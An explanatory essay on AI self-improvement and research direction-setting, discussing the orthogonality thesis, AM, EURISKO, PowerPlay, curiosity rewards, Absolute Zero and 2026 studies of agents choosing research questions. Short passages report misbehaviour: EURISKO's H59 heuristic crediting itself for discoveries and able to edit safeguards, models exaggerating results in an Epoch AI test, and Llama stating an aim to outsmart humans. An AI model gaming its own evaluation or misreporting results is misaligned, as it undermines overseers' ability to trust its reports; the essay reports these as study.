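Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. If so, a machine would not have to outgrow a simple goal as it became more intelligent. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. A system could be extremely good at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on an island.

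Bostrom draws some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. On this view, a machine could learn every fact about what is worth doing and still have a final goal that concerns only sand. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them.

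Goertzel objects to relying on what is possible "in principle", because some possibilities are too unlikely to worry about. His example is that the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He asks instead which goals very intelligent machines are likely to have in practice, and he thinks they are very unlikely to have stupid ones. Weinbaum went further, telling Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", so we can't seriously separate them.

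This is a good reply to anyone who uses the thesis to predict what future machines will want. It is a weaker defense of the claim that an explosion cannot happen without self-given final goals. That claim is false if a machine could keep improving itself while pursuing a goal that people gave it. The goal doesn't need to be a stupid one, either. "Do better AI research" is a complicated aim that many intelligent people already have, and nothing about it seems likely to make a more intelligent machine reject it.

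Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about how much self-improvement would follow from an arbitrary goal. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes up resources, the agent may even prefer to have less. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom expects an agent to value greater intelligence very highly in at least one special case, when its goals are almost unlimited and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

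So "almost any goal" is too broad a description of what could drive an explosion. A system whose only goal was to repair an export button would gain very little from redesigning itself. The goal has to be one for which more intelligence remains worth the effort, round after round. A researcher can meet this requirement by asking for better AI.

Bostrom also notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligent machine the goal people want it to have. If people failed to give it that goal, an explosion might be more dangerous, but it could still happen.

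### The regress

The requirement has a deeper problem if it means that the machine must choose its final goals for itself:

1. To choose a goal, and not just end up with one, a machine has to compare it with alternatives.
2. It needs a criterion to decide which alternative is better.
3. A criterion that guides its choices already works as a goal, because the machine picks whatever satisfies it best.
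4. If the machine chose that criterion too, it needed an earlier criterion to do so.
5. The machine hasn't existed forever, so the series must start with a criterion it didn't choose.

A machine might choose between curing diseases and proving theorems by working out which would help more people. In that case it already had the goal of helping people, and whichever it chose would be a subgoal. It could pick at random instead, but most of us wouldn't call that choosing a goal.

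Hill runs into the same problem when looking for where a desire could start in a Turing machine, the simple mathematical model of a computer. If the desire is data on the machine's tape, something must have put it there. If it is one of the machine's internal states, we can ask why the machine has that state. A random change to one bit could produce a new goal, but the change wouldn't be deliberate. Hill leaves the question open and asks computer scientists who believe in the singularity to explain where a machine's desires would come from.

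The same regress applies to people. Their desires also come from somewhere, including genes, parents and teachers, and nobody chose all of them. Neither people nor machines could have chosen all of their final goals, so the regress doesn't show that people have wills and machines don't. People have still made enormous progress in AI, so progress can't require choosing all of one's final goals.

A good reply is that goals can change without anyone choosing new ones. Evolution gave animals desires that no animal selected. Goertzel describes a child's interests changing as genes that become active at certain stages of growth interact with the child's experiences. People sometimes cause such changes knowingly. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and expects to love the child for its own sake, although they may not like children at the time.

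A machine could therefore end up with final goals that nobody gave it. Training might produce them by accident, or they might develop gradually, as Weinbaum and Veitas suggest. It would be hard to tell whether this had happened. For example, nobody asked the models that exaggerated their results in Epoch AI's test to do so, but the simplest explanation is that they were pursuing a high score.

The reply shows that machines could acquire new final goals, but not that an intelligence explosion requires this. Evolution has given people many different goals, and only a few people want to build AI. A machine whose goals drifted might become more interested in building its successor or lose interest.

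Goal drift could help start an intelligence explosion if there were many machines. Machines that happened to acquire the goal of building successors would build more of them, and their descendants would become more common, much as natural selection favours animals that want to reproduce. An explosion might begin this way without anyone asking for it, but this route would probably be slower than giving the machines the goal directly.

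### Which meaning of "choosing goals" is left?

"Choosing goals" can mean four things, and adopting final goals is the easiest to rule out as a requirement. Picking subgoals is clearly necessary, but current systems already do it whenever they decide which bug to look at first. The most plausible further requirement is direction-setting, which means choosing which problems to work on.

A final goal leaves most of these decisions open. For decades, many AI researchers had roughly the same aim, to build a machine that could think, but they moved from writing logical rules by hand to training neural networks. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to enhance its intelligence would, on Omohundro's argument, have a reason to look for improvements, but it would still have to decide where to look.

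A machine with a fixed final goal can also set its own direction. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals applies only to final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more. Weinbaum and Veitas may well be right that intelligence involves forming problems as well as solving them, but a machine can form new problems while pursuing the same final goal, like a scientist who spends a career trying to cure one disease.

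Landgrebe and Smith give an example that fits this weaker requirement much better than it fits their claim about will. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play Go extremely well, but its engineers had chosen the game and prepared the material it learned from. The program couldn't find another activity to master, but methods for generating new tasks might give it that ability without giving it a will.

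A machine could also revise its standard of success while keeping a fixed final goal. A machine whose final goal was to become better at AI research, and which used a benchmark only to measure its progress, would have a reason to replace the benchmark once it reached the top score.

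## How can a machine set its own problems?

Programs have been choosing some of their own problems since the 1970s. Usually, people write a rule that scores possible tasks, and the program invents tasks and works on those that score well. The methods differ mainly in what the rule rewards and how much of the rule the program can change.

### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, one of the earliest of these programs, for his thesis in the mid-1970s. It explored elementary mathematics without any particular theorem to aim for. As Lenat explains in *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), AM started with 115 basic concepts, mostly from set theory, and more than 200 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Each concept was like a form with 25 blanks for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. All AM ever did was pick a blank and try to fill it in:

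1. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of prime numbers.
2. Each task came with reasons. For instance, one heuristic proposed generalising any concept that had very few examples, because a less restrictive concept might be more interesting.
3. AM combined the reasons into a rating, with a bonus for tasks similar to the last one, and worked on the task with the highest rating. Better reasons also earned a task more computing time.
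4. The work could fill in blanks, create new concepts and add new tasks to the list.

AM found very few examples of equal sets, so it loosened the test for equality. One looser version was "has the same length as", which is a first step towards the idea of a number. Another heuristic was to study whatever makes a function give an extreme result. The primes are the numbers with the fewest divisors, so this heuristic leads to them once a program has the idea of a divisor. In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation, though it could not prove anything.

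Lenat tested how much the ranking mattered by making AM alternate between the best task and a random one. This slowed AM only by a factor of two, as we would expect if the random tasks achieved nothing and did no harm. But AM no longer looked like a rational researcher to the people watching. The experiment suggests that a program can make progress despite many bad choices if it also makes good ones and has time to spare, though it doesn't show how AM would have done with random tasks alone.

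### EURISKO

AM eventually ran out of productive things to do. Lenat at first thought this was because it could discover new areas of mathematics but not new heuristics for exploring them. His next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts, so it could use heuristics to modify heuristics. *EURISKO* (1983) gives an example in which the program took a heuristic that had often succeeded and changed an "and" to an "or" in the test for when to use it. The new version didn't help, so the program deleted it and wrote a heuristic against making that kind of change.

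EURISKO also chose tasks differently. It kept a separate list of tasks for each topic and stayed with one topic for a while, because Lenat thought that a researcher who drops a subject as soon as progress slows will make only superficial discoveries. Each concept had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which changed with experience.

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame. Each player in its national tournament had a trillion credits to design a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then simulated battles between fleets, compared the winners with the losers, and turned the differences into design rules. For example, when the simulations showed that enough armour made a ship invulnerable to energy guns, EURISKO lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100.

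The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with lots of small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost about 15 ships and destroyed about 5 of the opponent's 20, so the opponent lost a larger share of its strength. The fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with mostly fast ships that had no armour.

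Many of EURISKO's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

It is hard to say how much of this EURISKO chose for itself. Lenat selected games as the topic. After every 12 hours or so of running, he also went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gives himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and says that neither could have won alone. Schmidhuber argued in 1987 that EURISKO relied on its user to evaluate its ideas, and a survey he co-wrote, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), repeats the criticism. Lenat's account largely supports it. EURISKO came up with the strange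 designs, but without Lenat it would have wasted a great deal of time on bad ones.

EURISKO could also go wrong when it evaluated itself. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth close to the maximum of 999. Lenat found that whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Safeguards were difficult to build because the heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually stopped them from editing a small part of it. Luckily, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO deleted was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed.

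These faults are a problem for anyone who wants a machine to improve how it sets its own direction. H59 corrupted the records that EURISKO used to decide which heuristics to trust, though it didn't make EURISKO any worse at solving problems.

### Why AM and EURISKO stalled

Lenat and Brown reexamined AM's success in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* and concluded that it depended on representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. AM stored each concept as a short test written in the programming language Lisp. The test for a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its members is also a set. Changing "set" to "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was exploring short Lisp programs, and because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, small changes to these programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

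Making arbitrary changes to AM's definitions stopped working as they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because such changes usually break a long program. Heuristics were even harder to modify. Some had conditions or actions more than a page long, and Lenat found that altering them almost always gave useless results. He spent years dividing heuristics into smaller, labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, a high percentage of the changes became useful again. But EURISKO had to keep inventing new kinds of part, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

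If this explanation is right, a machine needs a language in which good problems are short enough to find. The smaller parts helped EURISKO in Traveller and in designing computer chips, where about one candidate device in 500 was interesting, but they produced no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM had seemed to promise a lot but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

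Language models have made this obstacle much smaller. Ren, Chen and colleagues point out that older systems had to search enormous spaces of low-level code, whereas today's systems can describe and plan changes in ordinary language. A model trained on a lot of human code can usually propose a sensible program, even one a page long.

### PowerPlay

AM could define new concepts all day without getting better at solving problems. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a method that accepts a new task only if it makes the program more capable. In each round, PowerPlay searches for a pair consisting of a task and a change to the program that solves tasks. It has to show that:

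- the present solver cannot do the new task;
- the changed solver can do it;
- the changed solver can still do every task it learned before.

Suppose the solver can reverse a list but can't sort one. Reversing a longer list is not an acceptable task, because the solver can probably do that already. Factoring a 500-digit number isn't either, because the search won't find a change to the solver that lets it do this in the time available. Sorting three numbers is acceptable, as long as the solver can still reverse lists after the change.

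PowerPlay takes the first pair of problem and solution that passes. It starts with pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so it tends to find the simplest task it can't yet do. Schmidhuber argues that searching for a problem and its solution together can be much easier than searching for a solution alone, because the program can choose an easy problem. Doing an old task with less time or memory also counts as a new task, and people can set a minimum saving.

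Schmidhuber argues that a real machine's limited memory prevents the program from inventing trivial tasks forever and storing each answer in unused space. Once memory is full, the program can add a task only by finding a more general method that covers several old ones. In many designs, he expects this to happen before memory fills up, since reusing old code is often quicker than writing new code. He also expects new tasks to become harder and harder to find.

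A more serious weakness is that PowerPlay never looks ahead. It might collect thousands of easy skills and put off a difficult one that would have been much more useful. Schmidhuber accepts this. He also accepts that the tasks a program sets itself may not help with the tasks people give it, and could even slow it down. In early experiments, small neural networks kept adding skills and reusing old ones, but this does not show that they would learn anything people need.

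### Curiosity as a reward for learning progress

PowerPlay is a simplified version of an older idea, which is to reward a machine for learning. The machine has a model that predicts what it will observe, and it earns a reward whenever the model improves. In its simplest form:

reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

A machine can set its own problems if it is rewarded for reducing its prediction error. For example, it might be able to watch a clock, the static on an untuned television, or an unfamiliar game. It already predicts the clock perfectly, so it can't improve and gets no reward. It guesses wrong about half of the black and white dots in the static, and more watching won't help, so it gets no reward there either. If its error on the game falls from 50% to 20%, it gets 30 points. A machine rewarded for surprise would watch the static forever, but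 this one would choose the game. Once it had mastered the game, it would have a reason to look for something else.

Boyden worried that a machine might give up on improvement and play video games instead. Curiosity of this kind would only partly prevent that. The reward from each game would run out, but a steady supply of new games could still keep the machine from building its successor.

In work published between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber put two learning programs in competition. One proposed an experiment, in the form of a small program, and predicted the result. The other could bet against it by predicting a different result. They then ran the experiment, and the winner took reward from the loser. A program could gain from an experiment only if their predictions differed, so each had to keep finding experiments whose results the other couldn't yet predict.

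Ideally, a curious machine would choose experiments according to all the learning they would eventually lead to, but Schmidhuber says this is still impractical. Even the simple version of curiosity takes a lot of work, because the machine has to study something before it can tell how much there was to learn. A practical system needs a quicker way to estimate how much it would learn.

### Absolute Zero

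When language models practise coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, people usually collect the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model make up the problems and also solve them. Each problem comes from a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model can turn this into three kinds of problem:

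- *Deduction.* Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- *Abduction.* Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- *Induction.* Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on examples the model hasn't seen.

A code executor, ordinary software that runs programs, computes the correct answers and checks the model's attempts. It also rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs when run twice. To encourage variety, the model's instructions include a few of its earlier problems and a request for something different. The researchers supplied only one starting program, which returned its input unchanged.

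As a solver, the model earns a reward for each correct answer. As a proposer, it earns a reward that depends on how often it can solve its own problem over several attempts:

reward = 1 − average solve rate, or 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1

| Average solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues are right that this reward favours problems of moderate difficulty, although the formula seems to favour almost impossible ones. The reason is that the system estimates the solve rate from a limited number of attempts. If a problem's true solve rate is *q* and the model makes *n* attempts, the average reward is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With four attempts, a problem with a true solve rate of 1% gets an average reward of only about 0.03, because all four attempts usually fail. Problems with a true solve rate of about 37% get the highest average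 reward, 0.47.

The solve rate is only a rough guide to learning progress, though. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess whether the output will be 0 or 1. The model would be right half of the time and, with four attempts, would earn an average reward of about 0.44 as the proposer, which is close to the maximum. But it would never improve, so a reward for learning progress would be zero.

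The training worked well. Zhao and colleagues tested several models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks and averaged the scores:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best similar model trained on problems from people. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the problems it set itself were about code. Llama gained less, and a version trained on human problems did better, at 20.5.

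"Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they knew what programming exercises look like. This may explain the most important result for direction-setting, which is that four-fifths of the improvement came without training the model to choose problems. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method, and to 45.4 when it still proposed problems but Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve them. Showing the model its earlier problems made a bigger difference, as it scored only 43.8 without them.

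Llama sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that people may no longer need to write the problems but still need to supervise the training.

### Self-play without human data in 2026

In self-play, a model practises on tasks or against opponents that it generates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to 2026, almost three-quarters of them from 2026. The researchers ran an extra search for self-play without human data because their first searches had covered it too thinly.

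The newer work has not given machines much more freedom to decide what counts as a good problem. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers use a fixed evaluator to improve a system. Very few let a system change its own definition of "better" without people checking the results. Training on self-generated material works for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but less well where it can't. There, a system may reward its own mistakes, or its output may become less and less varied.

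Chen and colleagues also divide direction-setting into two problems, checking whether a piece of work succeeded and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better evaluators can help with the first problem but don't solve the second. Absolute Zero has an excellent evaluator for answers, but it has only the solve rate for choosing which questions to ask.

### Is this only search under a human criterion?

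A sceptic could say that none of these programs really sets its own problems, because people always wrote the rule for choosing them:

| Method | What the machine chose | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts to define and explore | Starting concepts, heuristics and the rating system |
| EURISKO | Designs to test and new heuristics | The topic, the game's rules and regular pruning |
| PowerPlay | Each new task and the change that solves it | The range of possible tasks, the search method and the test for accepting a task |
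| Curiosity | What to observe or try next | The reward for learning progress |
| Absolute Zero | Each coding problem | The three kinds of problem, the reward and the code executor |

The sceptic is right about the facts, but they don't show that people chose the problems. Human researchers also start with standards they didn't choose, and a rule can leave many choices to the machine. Lenat gave EURISKO twenty large ships and got back 96 ships of a kind that experienced players laughed at, so he had clearly not chosen that fleet in advance.

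Unlike a fixed benchmark, some of these rules also don't run out of problems. Absolute Zero rewards harder problems as the model improves, so people could write the rule once and the machine would keep finding new problems for many rounds. Progress can still stop for other reasons. On benchmarks similar to its practice problems, the smallest Qwen model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

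The sceptic has a better argument against what these rules measure. PowerPlay, curiosity and Absolute Zero all measure how new, hard or learnable a problem is for the machine, but not whether its answer would be useful. One problem Absolute Zero generated was to calculate the area of a triangle. It would earn the same reward as a problem whose solution made AI training more efficient, if the model solved both equally often. This may be fine for practice, since people also learn from exercises with useless answers. But AI research requires choosing problems whose answers lead to better AI.

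People could add usefulness to the rule, but the machine would then need a way to measure it. Lenat noticed that a program that experiments in a simulator can't discover anything the simulator leaves out. If the simulator follows Newton's physics, the program might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. An AI system can avoid this limit by training real models and seeing how well they work, though this takes far more computing than running a short program. Epoch AI allowed 3,000 hours of chip time for each attempt at inventing a training method, so four attempts could take 12,000 hours and would give only a very rough estimate of the solve rate. That estimate would show how hard the problem was for the model, but not whether it was the right one to work on.

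## How well do current systems choose what to work on?

Research choices range from small ones, such as which explanation for a crash to test first, to much larger ones, such as which question to spend a year on. By late 2026, researchers had tested AI models on choices of several sizes. The models seem to do worse on larger choices, but the tests used different models and measures, so this is only a rough pattern.

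### The next step

Anthropic tested the smallest kind of choice, what step to take next, using records of its own staff's work. Between January and March 2026, its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as repeated crashes in training or a model's low benchmark score. The company found 129 moments when the researcher sent the session off course. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher's step or the proposed one was better.

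Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The difference is about 17 moments out of 129, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so neither figure means that the model chooses better than a researcher. A chess player shown only positions where an equally good player made a move they later regretted would usually suggest a better one. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so any hidden problems with them were never found.

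Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This sample favours the researcher, just as the first favours the model. If research consisted only of these two kinds of moment, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest would win half overall only if about two-thirds of the moments were detours. Skilled researchers presumably take detours much less often than that, so they probably still choose better next steps than the models do.

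Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they were all tested on the same moments. Anthropic treats the rise from 51% to 64% as an early sign that models are getting better at this kind of judgement. A model like Mythos Preview could already be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would need a way to tell when to take its advice.

### How to approach a question

Choosing an approach to somebody else's question is harder, because it can take days to find out whether the approach was any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work on the scale that conference reviewers use.

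One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect shifts in a table's data, which can make a model's predictions unreliable. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computer chips, and web access.

The graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They read a lot of earlier research, repaired faulty servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and the graders noticed that these ideas resembled the original authors' early approaches.

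The agents were much worse at deciding which ideas to keep. The one working on personas planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. A quick test of the first gave some basic positive results, and the agent stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

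Both agents tested their ideas on small sets of examples that they had picked by hand or generated. If a test this small revealed the value of a good idea only 30% of the time, an agent that dropped every idea after one failed test would discard 70% of its good ideas. The agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so they dropped their best ideas first and settled on the weakest.

An AI reviewer read the two agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Neither agent started again with a new approach, although each had more than half of its budget for model use left.

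Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent did find a real dataset, but it used up the $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that time trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to properly test the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose. But bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AI reviewer also gave the papers unfavorable reviews. A more important limitation is that stronger models now exist. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test it properly.

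The agents in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors designed their own experiments successfully, but they had a score that showed which ideas were working. Without such a score, an agent has to decide whether an experiment failed because of a bad idea or a bad test. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity or judgement, or became locked into an early belief. Knowing when to abandon an idea seems to be part of both solving a problem and choosing one, so the two parts of the claim may be harder to separate than its wording suggests.

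### Ideas that look good on paper

Models had looked better in earlier studies that asked them only for ideas. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. The first, published in 2024, involved more than 100 researchers in language processing and found that a model's research ideas seemed more novel than those of experts, though slightly less feasible. In the second, reported a year later, people carried out the ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

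One likely reason is that novelty is easy to see in a proposal, while many flaws show up only when somebody tries it. An idea may also seem new only because everyone who thought of it could see that it wouldn't work.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026. The AI agents had the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and machine learning systems, and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Human papers in the same area share only some ideas, so the benchmark uses the overlap among them as its standard. The AI proposals reached 26% of this standard in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

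The proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem and the reasons for studying it than on the concrete approach and the research plan. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a field's future directions into approaches that people will pursue, rather than finding those directions. This fits poorly with the two-part claim, which treats choosing problems as the part machines can't yet do. However, in two of the four set-ups the software gave each agent a topic, so those agents made only part of the choice themselves.

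Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect measure of an agent's judgement, because researchers follow fashions and those who published in 2026 knew about results that the agents couldn't see. Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers on expected chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so they were mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had overlooked.

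The comparison still puts the models at a disadvantage, because it sets their untested proposals against human papers whose ideas had survived months of testing. The agents also ran on fairly light or old models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the best models of late 2026 could do considerably better.

### The question itself

Ko Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Tokyo, let agents choose their own research questions within a broad area. A person wrote one or two sentences about the area. The agent then listed candidate questions, picked one, did the research and wrote a paper, with no advice from people. Fujimura developed the instructions over 13 runs and changed them each time. Five of these runs show how much the topics varied:

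| Instructions about the area | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 about mathematics | The chance that people share a birthday |
| Computer science, with problems of the AI era welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for AI agents | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
| Computer science, written for future AI research agents | 16 of 19 about AI behaviour or research practice | Whether agents check results less when the results support their hypothesis |
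| Computer science, written for people in the field | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Ranking documents in a search |
| No field, but a suggestion to look at problems in society | 14 of 15 about society | Monitoring chemicals in drinking water |

These were not controlled comparisons, because Fujimura also changed other instructions and sometimes the model. The last two rows come closest, since both runs used the same model in the same environment, but the new instructions also told the agent not to take topics from the limits on its own run. An earlier agent had apparently done this, as seven of its 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, which resembled the constraints it was working under.

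These agents kept very few of the same questions when one sentence of their instructions changed. That isn't necessarily poor judgement, since human researchers also write different papers for different readers. But a researcher with firm views about what matters would probably have kept more of their questions. The agents seem to need people to tell them what is important, although a very brief instruction can be enough.

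For the main test, Fujimura used a fixed set of instructions. The agent had to list at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later and, for each one, find decisions outside computer science that it might improve. The agent then wrote at least 12 questions and rejected any that failed certain checks, such as questions whose answers followed from a definition or couldn't be confirmed with public data. Another model criticised the best five before the agent made its choice.

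Five runs produced 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment, and five finished papers. One of the five runs was a pilot. Fujimura decided to count it after seeing three of the later results, and disclosed this. Choosing a topic took 33 to 72 minutes. The chosen questions were sensible but small, such as whether satellite data can detect year-to-year changes in tree cover.

Two AI models from other companies, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the papers. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini's average marks were 4.4 for correctness but 3.0 for novelty and 2.6 for generality, and Muse's were 3.8, 2.2 and 2.0. They rated most of the papers as about good enough for a workshop, but not for a leading conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. One paper, for example, presented a more accurate way to estimate yearly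 changes in the variety of Swiss crops, but predicting no change was more accurate still.

No person has graded these papers yet, and nobody has checked the AI reviewers' marks against human decisions, so the absolute scores mean little. But both reviewers rated correctness much higher than novelty, and that gap is probably informative. The agents could carry out a study well, and Fujimura thinks they were weakest at choosing questions whose answers matter.

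The agents also often came up with the same ideas, although they couldn't see each other's work. AlphaEarth, a set of yearly satellite data, was on the list of technologies in all five runs, and four of the five chosen studies used it. The first question proposed in every run was about heat.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio expects this kind of repetition to break a self-improving loop. Salvaggio compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that copies of one model will converge on the same tasks unless something adds variety. Results from Zhong and colleagues partly support this. Agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% on a measure of variety when they could propose anything, compared with 85% for human papers on machine learning systems.

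But the variety score rose to 53% when the software assigned each agent a topic and let it read earlier proposals. The software assigned topics by how common they were in the literature, so no person had to choose them. In Fujimura's runs, the instructions also caused some of the repetition, because few recent technologies come with free data and a public way to check the answer. Repetition seems fairly easy to reduce, but it is harder to get agents to make good choices. Giving them more information about their field changed the variety of their proposals much more than it changed how closely the proposals resembled human research.

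### Is research taste one more skill?

Researchers often call the ability to pick good questions and approaches "research taste". Anthropic suggests that models may learn it, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny and work out what another person believes after failing at both for a time. But it also says that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data, and that progress might then stall until somebody invented a new kind of model.

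Some researchers have tried to train taste directly. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learns from citations to judge which of two papers is better. A second model learns to propose ideas using these judgements. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to predict which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark before anyone runs the experiments. Even a moderately good predictor could be useful to a laboratory that has hundreds of ideas but only enough chips to test a few.

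This work makes it plausible that some parts of taste can be trained. But comparing two written ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, and citations reflect popularity as well as merit, so a model trained on them might learn to predict fashions. There is also much less to learn from for large decisions, since they are rare and the rejected options usually go untested.

Newer models don't necessarily have better taste, either. In the *IdeaTaste* benchmark, models trained before 2026 matched human ideas more often than later models did, even though the later models might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. The benchmark covered only six models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

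Kirgis and colleagues' results give some reason to expect progress. Their AI reviewer recognised faults that the agents failed to avoid. If models are better at judging research than at doing it, developers could use their judgements to train them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

A different reply is that AI research may not need much taste. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, takes this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that there is very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions". He answers that they solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without that ability.

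Patel thinks the ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value a question that opens up a new theory. AI companies mainly want whatever makes training more efficient or models smarter, even if it teaches them no theory. A system that keeps combining known ideas could therefore help them a great deal.

Patel's main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that they could have invented it two years earlier. They had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to run training in parallel and carry information across long texts.

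The transformer was a very important advance that needed little new theory, but a search might not have found it quickly. Researchers in 2015 could have combined existing ideas in many other ways, and we remember the transformer because it worked. A system without research taste would have had to test many of those other combinations too, so Patel's argument is strongest for a laboratory with plenty of spare chips.

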